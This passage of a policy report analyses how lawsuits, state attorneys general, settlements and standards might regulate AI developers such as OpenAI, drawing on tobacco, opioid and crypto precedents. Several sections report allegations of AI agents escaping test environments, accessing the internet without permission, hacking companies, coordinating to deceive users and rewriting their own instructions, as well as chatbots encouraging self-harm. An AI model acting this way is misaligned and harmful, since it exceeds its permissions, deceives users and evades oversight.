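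Private lawsuits are slow, which is a serious weakness. Garcia settled almost two years after her son's death, and the Raines' case was still unresolved more than 15 months after they sued. Developers replace their models several times in such a period, so a court may judge a product that is no longer on sale. A company can improve its products before trial, but only a preliminary order can require it to.

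Families who settle privately may get compensation sooner and avoid a painful trial, but the public loses the evidence and the ruling that a trial might have produced. Garcia's settlement may contain strict safety conditions or none at all, and other developers cannot use it to learn what the law requires.

Verdicts can also conflict, because juries in different states apply different law to different evidence. Judges have already disagreed about copyright. Two days after Alsup's ruling in *Bartz*, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same federal court ruled for Meta in a similar case, but only because the authors suing it had presented too little evidence. He criticised Alsup for giving too little attention to the risk that AI-generated books would flood the market, and thought that training on copyrighted books without permission would often be illegal.

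## State attorneys general and OpenAI

A state attorney general can sue an AI developer without having suffered any injury, a requirement that stops many private plaintiffs. OpenAI has been the main target among frontier developers. Delaware and California set conditions on its restructuring in October 2025, and by the end of October 2026 at least ten other states had sued it over ChatGPT.

### Powers under existing law

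The attorney general is a state's chief legal officer, and most states elect theirs. Every state has a consumer protection law similar to the one the FTC enforces, but the state laws often carry heavier penalties, including fines for a first offence. Kansas can seek up to $10,000 per violation, and another $10,000 if the customer belongs to a protected group such as people over 60, according to Kelley Drye's *State AGs And Consumer Protection*. If a judge counted one violation for each of 100,000 users in Kansas, the maximum would be $1 billion, though courts often award much less.

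Kansas officials told a law firm that existing law generally covers AI, but that updated statutes would make cases easier. The officials can subpoena documents before suing, much as the FTC does with a civil investigative demand. They prefer to end cases with court-enforceable consent judgments and avoid voluntary assurances, which are harder to enforce.

Attorneys general can also sue over a public nuisance and ask a court to order the defendant to end it. They supervise charities too, because a charity has no shareholders who could sue if its directors misused its assets. They often investigate large companies together, sharing staff and evidence, and then sue separately or negotiate a joint settlement.

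### The terms of OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit based in San Francisco, so Delaware and California both had authority over its charitable assets. In December 2024 it proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would have lost control of the business. In May 2025, after talks with the offices of attorneys general Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control.

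Jennings and Bonta finished their reviews on 28 October 2025. Jennings stated that she did not object to the new structure, provided certain conditions were met, and Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with the company. The restructuring removed the caps on investors' profits, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. In return, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the sole power to appoint the company's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, not shareholders' financial interests.

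The foundation's safety and security committee oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys its models. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair must sit on the foundation's board but not on the company's, though they can attend the company's board meetings and receive its papers. The foundation also had a year to ensure that at least two of its directors, including the chair, were not on the company's board.

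OpenAI must notify the office of Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings before making significant changes to its corporate governance. It also promised California Attorney General Rob Bonta that it would stay in the state and work to reduce risks to teenagers.

The attorneys general obtained all this in about ten months, without a new statute or a lawsuit. The terms reach further into frontier development than the chip controls or the FTC's demands because they give a committee of OpenAI's own foundation, rather than the company's management, the authority to stop a release. But the attorneys general don't have that authority themselves, and the terms don't specify a test result that would oblige the committee to act. If the committee approved a dangerous model, Jennings or Bonta would probably have to persuade a court that the directors had neglected the mission. Courts are usually reluctant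 to second-guess directors who followed a reasonable process.

#### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI twice paused some of its training in the summer and autumn of 2026. In September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. The committee exists to make such decisions, but no public account appears to credit it with any of them or to show that either attorney general invoked the 2025 terms. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* described the September pause as "OpenAI's own call".

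The committee may have pressed for the pauses in private, or managers may have acted because they expected it to press for them. Outsiders cannot tell, because the terms do not appear to require the committee to publish its decisions. A power to halt releases also does not fully address the breaches of 2026, in which agents escaped while OpenAI was training or testing them. The committee could have demanded better isolation for those tests, but only if it had known about the weakness beforehand.

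### Letters and subpoenas

Consumer enforcement started with letters in August 2025, when 44 attorneys general told Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies to stop their chatbots from harming children. According to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025), internal documents showed that Meta had allowed its assistants to flirt with children as young as eight.

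In December, 42 attorneys general, including those of the District of Columbia and three territories, sent a second letter, which, like the first, was not legally binding. They asked thirteen companies for safety testing, clear warnings and recall procedures, according to Legal Newsline's *McCuskey, others want AI companies to protect children*. They also cited at least six deaths and objected to "sycophantic and delusional" answers, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. Matthew Platkin of New Jersey, one of the letter's four leaders, filed the nonprofits' suit against five developers a year later.

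In June 2026 the states began to use compulsory powers. The Wall Street Journal reported on 11 June that 42 attorneys general were investigating OpenAI, and New York served the company with a subpoena the next day. According to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026), the records covered by the subpoena included those on advertising, health data, the treatment of minors and older people, and OpenAI's deep-learning models. Stan attributes the subpoena to New York and the investigation to the group, though some accounts describe a 42-state subpoena. OpenAI told Bloomberg Law that it was cooperating (*OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026).

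OpenAI had confidentially filed on 8 June to list its shares. As theinnovationattorney explains in *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, a company preparing to list must disclose material government investigations that may lead to enforcement. The states' investigation could therefore make OpenAI less attractive to investors long before any court decided whether it had broken the law.

The Hugging Face breach led some attorneys general to question how developers test frontier models. In August, 15 of them demanded an explanation from OpenAI. State AG Report's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Calling for OpenAI Transparency* notes that all 15 were Republicans. In their letter (Iowa Attorney General, 2026), they criticised the company for running the agent without its usual filters against hacking and for failing to check that the test environment was isolated.

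### Florida's suit

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, had opened a criminal investigation in April into ChatGPT's alleged role in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. Prosecutors had reviewed the accused gunman's conversations with the chatbot. OpenAI replied that the shooting was a tragedy but that ChatGPT was not responsible for it.

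The civil complaint has ten counts. According to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*, four of them allege unfair or deceptive trade practices. Negligence and product liability account for two each, and the remaining two allege fraudulent misrepresentation and a public nuisance. In the complaint, the Florida Attorney General asks the court to stop the alleged practices "in the State of Florida" and to hold Sam Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct". The claim against Altman could concern OpenAI's managers more than a penalty the company would pay.

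OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court, but federal judge Aileen Cannon returned it to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Her ruling did not decide whether Florida is right about ChatGPT.

On 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction that would go much further than the original complaint. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), it would bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval. It would also keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT and stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

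The 39-page motion uses OpenAI's own warnings as evidence. Altman had recently told the UN Security Council that the company "should not train models" without an extremely strong case that people could control them. Paul Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's board, had said he saw a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. According to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*, Uthmeier argued that the defendants had in effect endorsed his request. That overstates their position, because Altman's support for limits on the whole industry does not commit OpenAI to stopping alone.

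OpenAI answered that it had paused training its most capable models three days earlier and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The company can therefore argue that the court has nothing urgent to stop. Uthmeier can reply that OpenAI could end a voluntary pause at any time. The court does not appear to have ruled on his motion by early December 2026.

### The suits of 14 October 2026

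Eight more states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts. Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* names the same eight and quotes material from each attorney general. A report that counted nine probably included Florida's earlier case. Texas sued later that month under its own deceptive trade practices law, according to The Post Newspaper's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026).

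The complaints share much of their wording. Idaho and West Virginia both blame OpenAI for "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", and Texas's press release closely follows a passage in Iowa's filing about mass shooters, suicide and minors becoming addicted to ChatGPT. Sharing drafts saves small offices a lot of work, but it also makes a weak argument in one complaint likely to appear in the others.

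The eight states suing OpenAI mainly claim that it told the public ChatGPT was safe while knowing that it could encourage self-harm, reinforce delusions and give dangerous medical advice. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT gets teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. The states also allege that OpenAI created a public nuisance by endangering their residents' health, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). Nebraska relies partly on its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. The legislature passed that act in 2025, so Nebraska's case relies partly on recent legislation.

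Some of the complaints also cite the agent breaches. Kansas alleges that models accessed the internet without permission, hacked other companies, coordinated to deceive their users and wrote themselves new instructions. Nebraska asks the court to stop "unreasonably dangerous activities" that could harm the economy or compromise government computers. These allegations help the states argue that OpenAI's safety promises were misleading in general, not only about children.

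Besides changes to ChatGPT, the states want civil penalties, damages and the profits OpenAI allegedly made from young users who were harmed, Geo News (2026) reports. Some also want it to delete personal information it allegedly collected unlawfully from minors, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). The boldest request is for an order barring OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values.

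OpenAI said that it had built industry-leading protections for younger users and wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". That is a fair objection to the proposed limit, which would not apply to Anthropic, Google or xAI. OpenAI's defence against the chatbot claims may depend on when the alleged events took place. Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* notes that all the allegations could concern events before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. But Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns for children's safety online, found in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended. By early December, no court appeared to have ruled on the substance of any of the eight suits.

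### What a court would have to find to limit self-improving models

A judge would first need a legal wrong that the order could remedy. Public nuisance fits better than deception, because it allows a court to end a dangerous activity, while the usual remedy for a false claim about safety is to stop making it. The state would have to show that developing such models unreasonably interferes with its residents' safety, or is about to. The breaches are useful evidence because they have already happened, but most of the known victims were outside the states that sued.

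State attorneys general have an advantage over the four nonprofits that asked for a freeze in November. Many consumer protection laws let attorneys general seek an injunction in the public interest, so they need not show that the state lost money. In some states, they can also obtain an injunction by proving a violation, without having to prove that money could not repair the harm.

The judge would then have to define what counts as a model that can improve itself. A narrow definition might cover only systems that alter their own weights without human involvement. A broad one would include any model that writes code or runs experiments for its successor, and so affect much of OpenAI's ordinary research. The judge could hold OpenAI in contempt for misinterpreting the order, so an appeals court would expect the order to be clear.

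Alignment is harder still, because researchers have no accepted test that proves a model will follow human values, and people disagree about what those values are. If a court took "ensure" literally, OpenAI could probably never satisfy the condition, and the order would amount to a permanent ban. A judge could make the condition workable by appointing an independent evaluator and requiring strong evidence that people can monitor the model and shut it down. Altman's statement to the Security Council would help the states, since a judge could hold OpenAI to a standard that its own chief executive had proposed.

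Another difficulty is that a state's order may not reach research done elsewhere, and OpenAI does most of its research in California, where it has its headquarters. Florida's statute provides for injunctions that are "effective throughout the state", and Tom's Hardware doubts that an order under it would have force outside Florida. A state court can sometimes order a company under its jurisdiction to act in another state, but OpenAI would argue that the Constitution prevents Iowa or Florida from regulating research for the whole country. California is better placed to issue an order covering that research, but it was not among the ten states that had sued by the end of October.

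A court therefore seems much more likely to order age checks and corrected advertising than to stop a training run. A settlement could go further, because OpenAI can agree to terms that a judge would hesitate to impose. In August 2026 Meta accepted new child-safety measures in an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media. The settlement came almost three years after dozens of states sued Meta in October 2023.

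### Political reach and limited staff

Attorneys general from both parties have shown that they will act on AI while Congress is stalled. HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (2026) reports that Kris Kobach, the Republican attorney general of Kansas, said it would be "foolish" to wait and pointed out that most of the 150 or more AI bills in Congress had not received a committee vote. The 2025 letters had broad support from both parties, but Arizona's Kris Mayes was the only Democrat among the eight attorneys general in the October suits. Republican participation still matters because these officials are asking courts to limit AI development while a Republican president opposes binding rules.

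State attorneys general's offices are not set up to supervise frontier research. The Kansas office handles about 4,000 consumer complaints a year with what Kelley Drye calls a relatively small staff, and the work ranges from charities to sexually violent predators. Few offices employ anyone who could judge whether a training run is safe. They could hire experts for a lawsuit, but enforcing a long-term order would require someone to check OpenAI's models for years.

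States with limited staff can hire private law firms. PYMNTS's *Eight States Bring Parallel Lawsuits Against OpenAI Over Safety Issues* reports that at least six states had previously hired outside firms for suits against technology companies. Such firms often work for a share of any money the state recovers, so a small state can sue a company with far more lawyers and spend little if the suit fails. But this arrangement also gives the firm a reason to prefer a large payment to safety conditions, which earn it nothing. An attorney general can guard against this by keeping control of the settlement. It is unclear how the states are paying for the OpenAI cases.

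### Federal attempts to override the states

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. The order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and it mainly targets statutes written for AI. Most of the claims against OpenAI rest on laws that apply to businesses generally.

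Congress could override the states, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. None of the three main federal bills would displace stronger state law. To stop these suits, Congress would have to exempt AI companies from ordinary consumer protection law, which would be much harder to defend to voters than a single national standard.

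## Tobacco, opioids and crypto as precedents

Regulation by enforcement means setting an industry's rules through lawsuits and settlements instead of announcing them in advance. State attorneys general used this approach against cigarette makers in the 1990s and, with cities and counties, against opioid companies from 2014. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices financial markets, tried it against cryptocurrency companies. The tobacco and opioid suits produced national settlements, though very late, while most of the SEC's big crypto cases ended when a new president took office. People who want to sue AI developers often cite tobacco as their model.

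### How lawsuits make rules

After a lawsuit over one company's past conduct, other companies study the result and adjust their own. The law review article *Regulation by Enforcement* (2024) gives the example of the FTC's privacy settlements, which companies consult when they write their own privacy policies. Two scholars have called these settlements "a common law of privacy". In 1947 the Supreme Court ruled that an agency may make policy case by case even where it could have written a general rule.

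An agency may sue rather than write a rule because Congress has not clearly authorised it to write one, because a lawsuit is quicker, or because it wants to avoid the scrutiny of rulemaking. *Regulation by Enforcement* warns that such an agency learns less from outsiders, may pursue some companies and ignore others, and risks a ruling that shrinks its powers.

Companies usually object that they had no fair notice. The Constitution's guarantee of due process bars the government from punishing people for breaking a rule they could not reasonably have known about. In 2019 President Trump signed an executive order restating this principle for federal agencies, and President Biden revoked it in 2021. *Regulatory Pluralism* presents the executive order as a protection for small businesses that cannot afford large law firms. The objection works best against fines and is much weaker against an order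 about future conduct, because the company then learns the rule before it can break it.

### Tobacco

Magazines began reporting a link between smoking and lung cancer in the early 1950s, and a factory worker with lung cancer sued R.J. Reynolds in 1954. Over the next four decades, smokers and their families filed hundreds of suits and collected nothing, according to *Pursuing Public Health Through Litigation* (Engstrom and Rabin, 2021). The companies refused to settle any claim, questioned plaintiffs about personal details such as their churchgoing and their fingernails, and argued that smokers had chosen the risk. One family won $400,000 at trial but lost the award on appeal, and their lawyers dropped the case after nearly a decade because it had cost too much.

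Congress had meanwhile made such suits harder. It required warnings on cigarette packets from 1966, and the Supreme Court later held that a 1969 labelling law blocked most claims that the companies had failed to warn smokers. A weak statute can therefore protect an industry from stronger action in court.

#### The states' suits and the company documents

On 23 May 1994 Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, sued the tobacco companies to recover what the state had spent on treating poor smokers. Because the plaintiff was the state, the companies could not argue to a jury that the plaintiff had chosen to smoke. Moore also hired experienced private lawyers who could afford a long lawsuit. Most states had filed similar suits by the summer of 1997.

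Judges in Mississippi and Minnesota refused to dismiss the states' lawsuits against tobacco companies, which let the states demand internal documents. Whistleblowers had begun leaking some in 1993, and Minnesota's suit alone uncovered about 35 million pages. The documents showed that the companies had manipulated nicotine levels, paid for misleading research and cultivated teenagers as "replacement" smokers.

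In 1997 the states and the tobacco companies negotiated a $368.5 billion deal that would have given the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over nicotine and protected the companies from future class actions. Congress never approved the deal, so they negotiated settlements that didn't need its approval. The companies agreed to pay four states about $40 billion, and in November 1998 they signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the other 46, worth about $206 billion over 25 years. The annual payments continue for as long as the companies that signed sell cigarettes in the United States, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *The Master Settlement Agreement*.

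The agreement banned billboards, cartoons, branded merchandise, paid placement in films and any marketing aimed at young people. It also closed three industry bodies, funded a public education campaign and made the companies publish their documents online. But it still allowed shops near schools to display small outdoor signs and Marlboro to keep its cowboy, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Summary of the Master Settlement Agreement (MSA)*. It did not require the companies to change their cigarettes.

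#### Smoking after the settlement

The share of high school students who smoked regularly fell from 36.4% in 1997 to 6.0% in 2019. Adult smoking fell less sharply. Engstrom and Rabin put it at about 42% in the early 1960s, and the American Lung Association (2026) gives 23.3% for 2000 and 10.8% for 2023. The adult rate therefore fell by about half a percentage point a year both before and after the settlement. Relative to the number of people still smoking, the annual decline roughly doubled, from under 2% to more than 3%.

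The settlement probably contributed, partly because the companies raised prices by 45 cents a packet within days to pay for it. But states were also raising cigarette taxes and banning smoking in bars and restaurants. *Dramatic Reductions in Cigarette Smoking Prevalence among High School Youth* concludes that the agreement "facilitated and coincided with" other policies, which makes its own effect hard to isolate.

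States have spent little of their tobacco money on reducing smoking. In fiscal year 2026 they expect about $7 billion from settlements and $14.7 billion from tobacco taxes, but plan to spend $729 million on prevention and help with quitting, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Total FY2026 State Tobacco Prevention Spending vs. State Tobacco Revenue*. Federal health officials recommend $3.3 billion. North Carolina once gave $42 million of its settlement money to tobacco farmers. Jayawardhana, Bradford and colleagues (2014) found in *Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) Spending and Tobacco Control Efforts* that higher payments per resident were associated with weaker tobacco control. One possible reason is that states came to depend on income that shrinks when people quit. In the states' defence, treating smokers had for years used up money that could have gone to roads and libraries.

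#### The wait for the FDA

The FDA claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996, relying heavily on tobacco companies' documents as evidence that the companies intended nicotine to act as a drug. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not given the FDA that power. Congress granted it in 2009, eleven years after the 1998 settlement and 45 years after the Surgeon General declared that smoking caused lung cancer.

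Engstrom and Rabin argue that the suits helped bring about this legislation by attracting attention, exposing the documents and turning the public against the industry. Philip Morris was the second most admired company in America in a 1990 survey, but had the worst reputation in a different survey in 1999. Engstrom and Rabin admit that it is hard to prove that the suits caused Congress to act, and that litigation can backfire. After cities sued gun makers, for example, Congress passed a law in 2005 that shielded the industry from most such claims.

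The settlement has also remained useful since 2009 because it lets the attorneys general enforce some marketing limits that go beyond the FDA's powers. The companies agreed to those limits, so they cannot challenge them as unconstitutional. A settlement could likewise prevent an AI developer from challenging its terms under the First Amendment, which developers often invoke.

### Opioids

Purdue Pharma started selling OxyContin, a powerful painkiller, in 1996. By 2000 it was clear that people could easily defeat the pill's slow-release design and take the whole dose at once. At least 5,000 people later sued, and nearly all of them failed, partly because Purdue blamed them for misusing the drug. As with tobacco, governments did much better. Chicago sued in 2014, and thousands of cities, counties, states and tribes followed. From December 2017, one federal judge in Ohio, Dan Polster, supervised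 most of the cases.

The drug maker Johnson & Johnson and three large distributors agreed in 2021 to pay up to $26 billion in an opioid settlement that took effect in April 2022. Other manufacturers and the pharmacy chains CVS, Walgreens and Walmart soon settled too, and the total now exceeds $50 billion. The lawyers had learned from the tobacco settlement, so at least 85% of the money from the $26 billion deal has to go towards dealing with the opioid epidemic. The distributors also had to set up a shared system for spotting suspicious orders, and Johnson & Johnson promised not to sell opioids for ten years, although it had already stopped selling them in the United States.

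#### Purdue's bankruptcy

Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019. Its owners, the Sackler family, offered up to $6 billion if the court would protect them from opioid lawsuits, including lawsuits by people who had not accepted the deal. In June 2024 the Supreme Court rejected the deal 5–4. It held that bankruptcy law does not allow a court to take away people's claims against someone who is not bankrupt unless those people consent.

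Under the replacement plan, which a judge approved in November 2025, the Sacklers and Purdue will pay about $7.4 billion, and anyone who rejects the deal can still sue the family. The ruling against the original plan delayed payments to victims by more than a year but led to a larger offer. An AI developer facing huge claims might also try to use bankruptcy to protect its founders or investors.

#### Conflicting rulings on public nuisance

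In many of the opioid suits, plaintiffs claimed that the companies had created a public nuisance, and courts disagreed on whether public nuisance law applies to selling a legal product. An Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million, but the state's supreme court overturned the award in 2021. In Ohio, two counties won $650 million from pharmacy chains before the state's supreme court ruled in 2024 that a product liability statute barred such claims. A federal judge in San Francisco, however, found Walgreens liable in 2022.

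The most relevant ruling for AI may be from West Virginia, one of the states now suing OpenAI. A federal trial judge rejected the nuisance claim of a city and county there in 2022, but an appeals court revived it in October 2025. West Virginia's courts do not have to follow that decision, but it gives the state a better precedent than Ohio or Oklahoma would have. Defendants in the opioid cases settled partly because they could not predict how a court would rule, and OpenAI faces similar uncertainty.

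#### Deaths before and after the settlements

Opioids killed about 50,000 Americans in 2019, around 80,000 a year from 2021 to 2023, and about 55,000 in 2024. The first large settlement took effect when deaths were close to their peak, and they fell sharply two years later.

The settlements do not deserve most of the credit for the fall in deaths. They paid for addiction treatment and for naloxone, which reverses overdoses, and this probably saved lives. But doctors had been prescribing fewer opioids since 2012, and pills were no longer the main cause of death when the companies accepted binding limits on how they sold them. By 2022 most of the deaths involved illegally made fentanyl, and changes in its supply may explain much of the fall. Engstrom and Rabin had warned that opioid users, unlike most smokers, could switch to a more dangerous product when the legal one became harder to get.

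### Crypto

Companies that sell shares or other securities to the public normally have to register them with the SEC and disclose information about the business. The law also counts "investment contracts" as securities. In a 1946 case about Florida orange groves, the Supreme Court defined these as investments of money in a common enterprise with the expectation of profits from other people's efforts. In July 2017 the SEC warned that some digital tokens met this definition. It wrote few rules for crypto but had taken roughly 140 enforcement actions by mid-2023.

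#### Ripple and Coinbase

In December 2020, the SEC sued Ripple, a payments company, for selling $1.3 billion of a token called XRP without registering it. Jay Clayton, who now leads the SI Force, was in his last days as the SEC's chairman. Ripple said the agency had never made clear that XRP was a security.

In July 2023 Judge Analisa Torres ruled that Ripple's sales to institutions had broken the law but that its anonymous sales on exchanges had not. She rejected Ripple's fair-notice defence for the institutional sales, finding that the 1946 Howey test was clear enough. The following year she issued an injunction against further violations and fined Ripple $125 million, compared with the roughly $2 billion the SEC had sought.

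The SEC sued Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, in June 2023 for running an unregistered securities exchange. Coinbase, which had petitioned the SEC the year before to write rules for crypto, argued that it had not been given fair notice that its business was illegal. It pointed out that the SEC had allowed it to sell its own shares to the public in 2021, though this did not amount to approval of its business. In March 2024 a judge rejected the fair-notice argument and let most of the case continue. But in January 2025 an appeals court held that the SEC had not properly explained its refusal to write the rules Coinbase had requested.

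#### The dismissals and the new law

President Trump returned to office that month, and in February the SEC dropped its case against Coinbase. It soon dropped suits against other large exchanges, including Kraken and Binance. The Ripple case was harder to undo because a court had already entered judgment. The SEC and Ripple asked Torres to lift the injunction and let Ripple pay only $50 million, but she refused. They dropped their appeals in August 2025, which left the full fine and the injunction in place.

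In July 2025 Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which requires issuers of stablecoins (crypto tokens meant to keep a fixed value) to hold reserves against them. The House also passed a broader bill on crypto markets and sent it to the Senate. The industry had spent well over $100 million on the 2024 elections, partly to escape the SEC's lawsuits. The SEC's enforcement thus helped produce legislation, but largely on terms the companies wanted.

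The count in the table starts at the first clear official or public evidence of harm. For crypto, this is the SEC's warning, although investors had already lost money on tokens.

| Industry | Harm clear | Binding terms | Years | What the suits won | Whether it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 1964 | 1998 | 34 | More than $200 billion, marketing limits, public documents | Still in force |
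| Opioids | 2000 | 2022 | 22 | More than $50 billion, limits on sales and distribution | In force, with payments due for years |
| Crypto | 2017 | 2024, for Ripple | 7 | A $125 million fine and an injunction | Ripple judgment stands, most large pending cases dropped |

### How well AI fits the pattern

Attorneys general and campaigners already draw the comparison. Swift (2025) reports that Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, described the states' social media cases as successors to those over tobacco and opioids when he became president of the attorneys general's national association. Swift also reports that the states were taking a stand on chatbots. In *New Addiction Lawsuits May Be Best Bet to Tame Big AI*, the psychiatrist Allen Frances and the lawyer Grunschlag expect lawsuits to do more than publicity or lobbying to protect psychiatric patients. The comparison is much stronger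 for chatbots that harm their users than for the dangers of frontier development.

#### Victims a court can count

When Mississippi sued the tobacco companies, it could show the court what it had spent on treating smokers. Cigarettes still kill about 480,000 Americans a year, enough for researchers to measure their effect very accurately. Far fewer deaths are known to have been linked to chatbots, and developers can dispute the cause of each.

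Miller, a litigator, replies in *AI Chatbots Raise Risks of Opioid-Style Litigation Over Suicides* that overdoses also happened before anyone made oxycodone, the drug in OxyContin, and that this did not save the opioid industry from litigation. Miller has a point. Plaintiffs in chatbot cases may even have better evidence in one respect than tobacco plaintiffs did, because a developer's records can show exactly what its model told a person before a death, and tobacco companies had nothing comparable.

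The agent breaches of 2026 also had identifiable victims, but most suffered modest losses. States cannot sue to recover the costs of a catastrophe that has not happened, because it has no victims.

#### Damaging documents

Plaintiffs won the tobacco cases because documents showed that the companies had concealed what they knew. The Next Web's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* argues that the AI suits follow the same structure and that their success may depend on finding similar evidence inside OpenAI. The RealClearMarkets opinion article *Before Radio, TV and Social Media, Books Threatened Kids* (2026) objects that no industry sued since tobacco has matched its combination of scientific certainty and documented misconduct.

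In 1994 tobacco executives swore to Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive, whereas the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic regularly warn that their technology could be catastrophic. These warnings make it easy to prove that the AI companies knew of a danger but hard to prove that they hid it. The states can answer that general warnings about future AI did not inform parents about the chatbots their children were using. The subpoenas and lawsuits of 2026 may uncover clearer evidence of concealment, but the public has seen nothing on the scale of the tobacco archive.

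#### A product that stays the same

The cigarettes on sale in 1998 were much like those of 1954, so decades of research still applied to them. AI models change so quickly that a settlement banning one model's behaviour could be out of date before a judge approved it. A settlement would last longer if it governed the company's conduct, for example by requiring it to publish safety tests or stop advertising a chatbot to children.

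The opioid cases also show the risk that users will switch to substitutes. If a settlement restricted OpenAI alone, some users would move to competitors or to models they could download and run themselves. The tobacco agreement began with the four largest manufacturers and eventually covered more than 45 companies. An AI agreement would need to be similarly broad, but many developers of downloadable models are Chinese and would be hard to include.

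Cigarettes were also easier to oppose because they have little social value. Doctors need opioids, and millions of people use AI for ordinary work, so courts and officials have good reason to want safer products rather than a much smaller industry.

#### An agency that keeps going

Regulators have to remain willing to pursue a case until it ends. The SEC's retreat on crypto is a serious warning about relying on the FTC or any other federal agency to discipline AI developers. State suits are less vulnerable to political change, because no president can dismiss them and officials in each state would have to decide separately to drop their own. The tobacco and opioid suits had support from attorneys general of both parties, and the settlements are contracts or court orders that later officials can't simply cancel.

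That independence is also controversial. Scholars have called the tobacco agreement the functional equivalent of a federal law, although no legislature voted for its national terms. An article in Just Security criticises a proposal to use the same coordinated approach against social media companies, arguing that they may resemble tobacco companies less than they seem to and that the approach would probably have more drawbacks and fewer benefits than its supporters expect. The same problem would be more serious if attorneys general used an AI settlement to decide how capable a model may be.

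#### Fair notice and timing

OpenAI could hardly claim it had no notice of the duty not to mislead parents, since state consumer protection laws are decades old. It would have a better argument against a large fine for failing to isolate test agents in a particular way, because no rule specified how developers should do it. Officials could reduce this problem by publishing what they expect. The 42 attorneys general who wrote to AI companies in December 2025 did some of this, but Meyer says in *It's Time to Hold AI Companies Liable* that the companies appear to have largely ignored their list of requests. Attorneys general could make those requests enforceable by putting them into a settlement.

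They would also need to decide in advance where the money goes. Tech Policy Press' *Why We Need a Truth Campaign for the AI Era* objects that large technology fines have gone into general government funds, and cites the $5 billion Facebook agreed to pay the FTC in 2019. Engstrom and Rabin recommend restricting how governments can spend settlement money and requiring defendants to publish their documents. An archive of AI companies' safety research could be more valuable than the payment, although developers would reasonably want to withhold anything that helped people build weapons.

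Even a successful campaign would be slow. The tobacco companies signed the national agreement four and a half years after Mississippi sued, and the first big opioid settlement took effect eight years after Chicago sued. On the tobacco timetable, the campaign that began with Florida's suit against OpenAI in June 2026 would produce a national settlement around the end of 2030.

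## Technical standards and the EU AI Act

A written industry standard for isolating test agents would make it easier for courts and attorneys general to judge whether OpenAI had isolated its agents properly. A technical standard is an agreed document that sets out requirements, tests or procedures, such as how much load a lift cable must bear. Private bodies write most standards, and companies can usually choose whether to follow them. The European Union nevertheless planned to rely on standards for many details of its AI Act. The first of these standards took about as long to produce as the Act itself, and lawmakers postponed some of the Act's main duties partly because of the lack of standards.

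### How a voluntary standard gains force

A statute can give legal effect to a standard. In EU product law, the European Commission asks a standards body to write a document, checks the result and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The document is then a harmonised standard. A company that follows it benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume the company complies with the parts of the law that the standard covers. A company can use another method, but it has to show that the method meets the law's requirements.

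Texas uses a lighter version of this approach. Its AI law, in force since January 2026, gives a company a defence if it finds a violation through its own review and substantially follows guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI.

A customer can also write a standard into a contract, as GSA did with some NIST material in its clause for language models. A supplier that then ignores the standard breaks the contract, even if no law mentions the standard.

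Courts can treat a standard as evidence of reasonable care. In 1928 two tugboats lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey because they had no working radios and missed the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but in 1932 a federal appeals court held these owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be careless. An AI developer sued for negligence would therefore have a useful but incomplete defence if it had followed a published standard, and would have to explain why if it had ignored one.

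### From request to Official Journal

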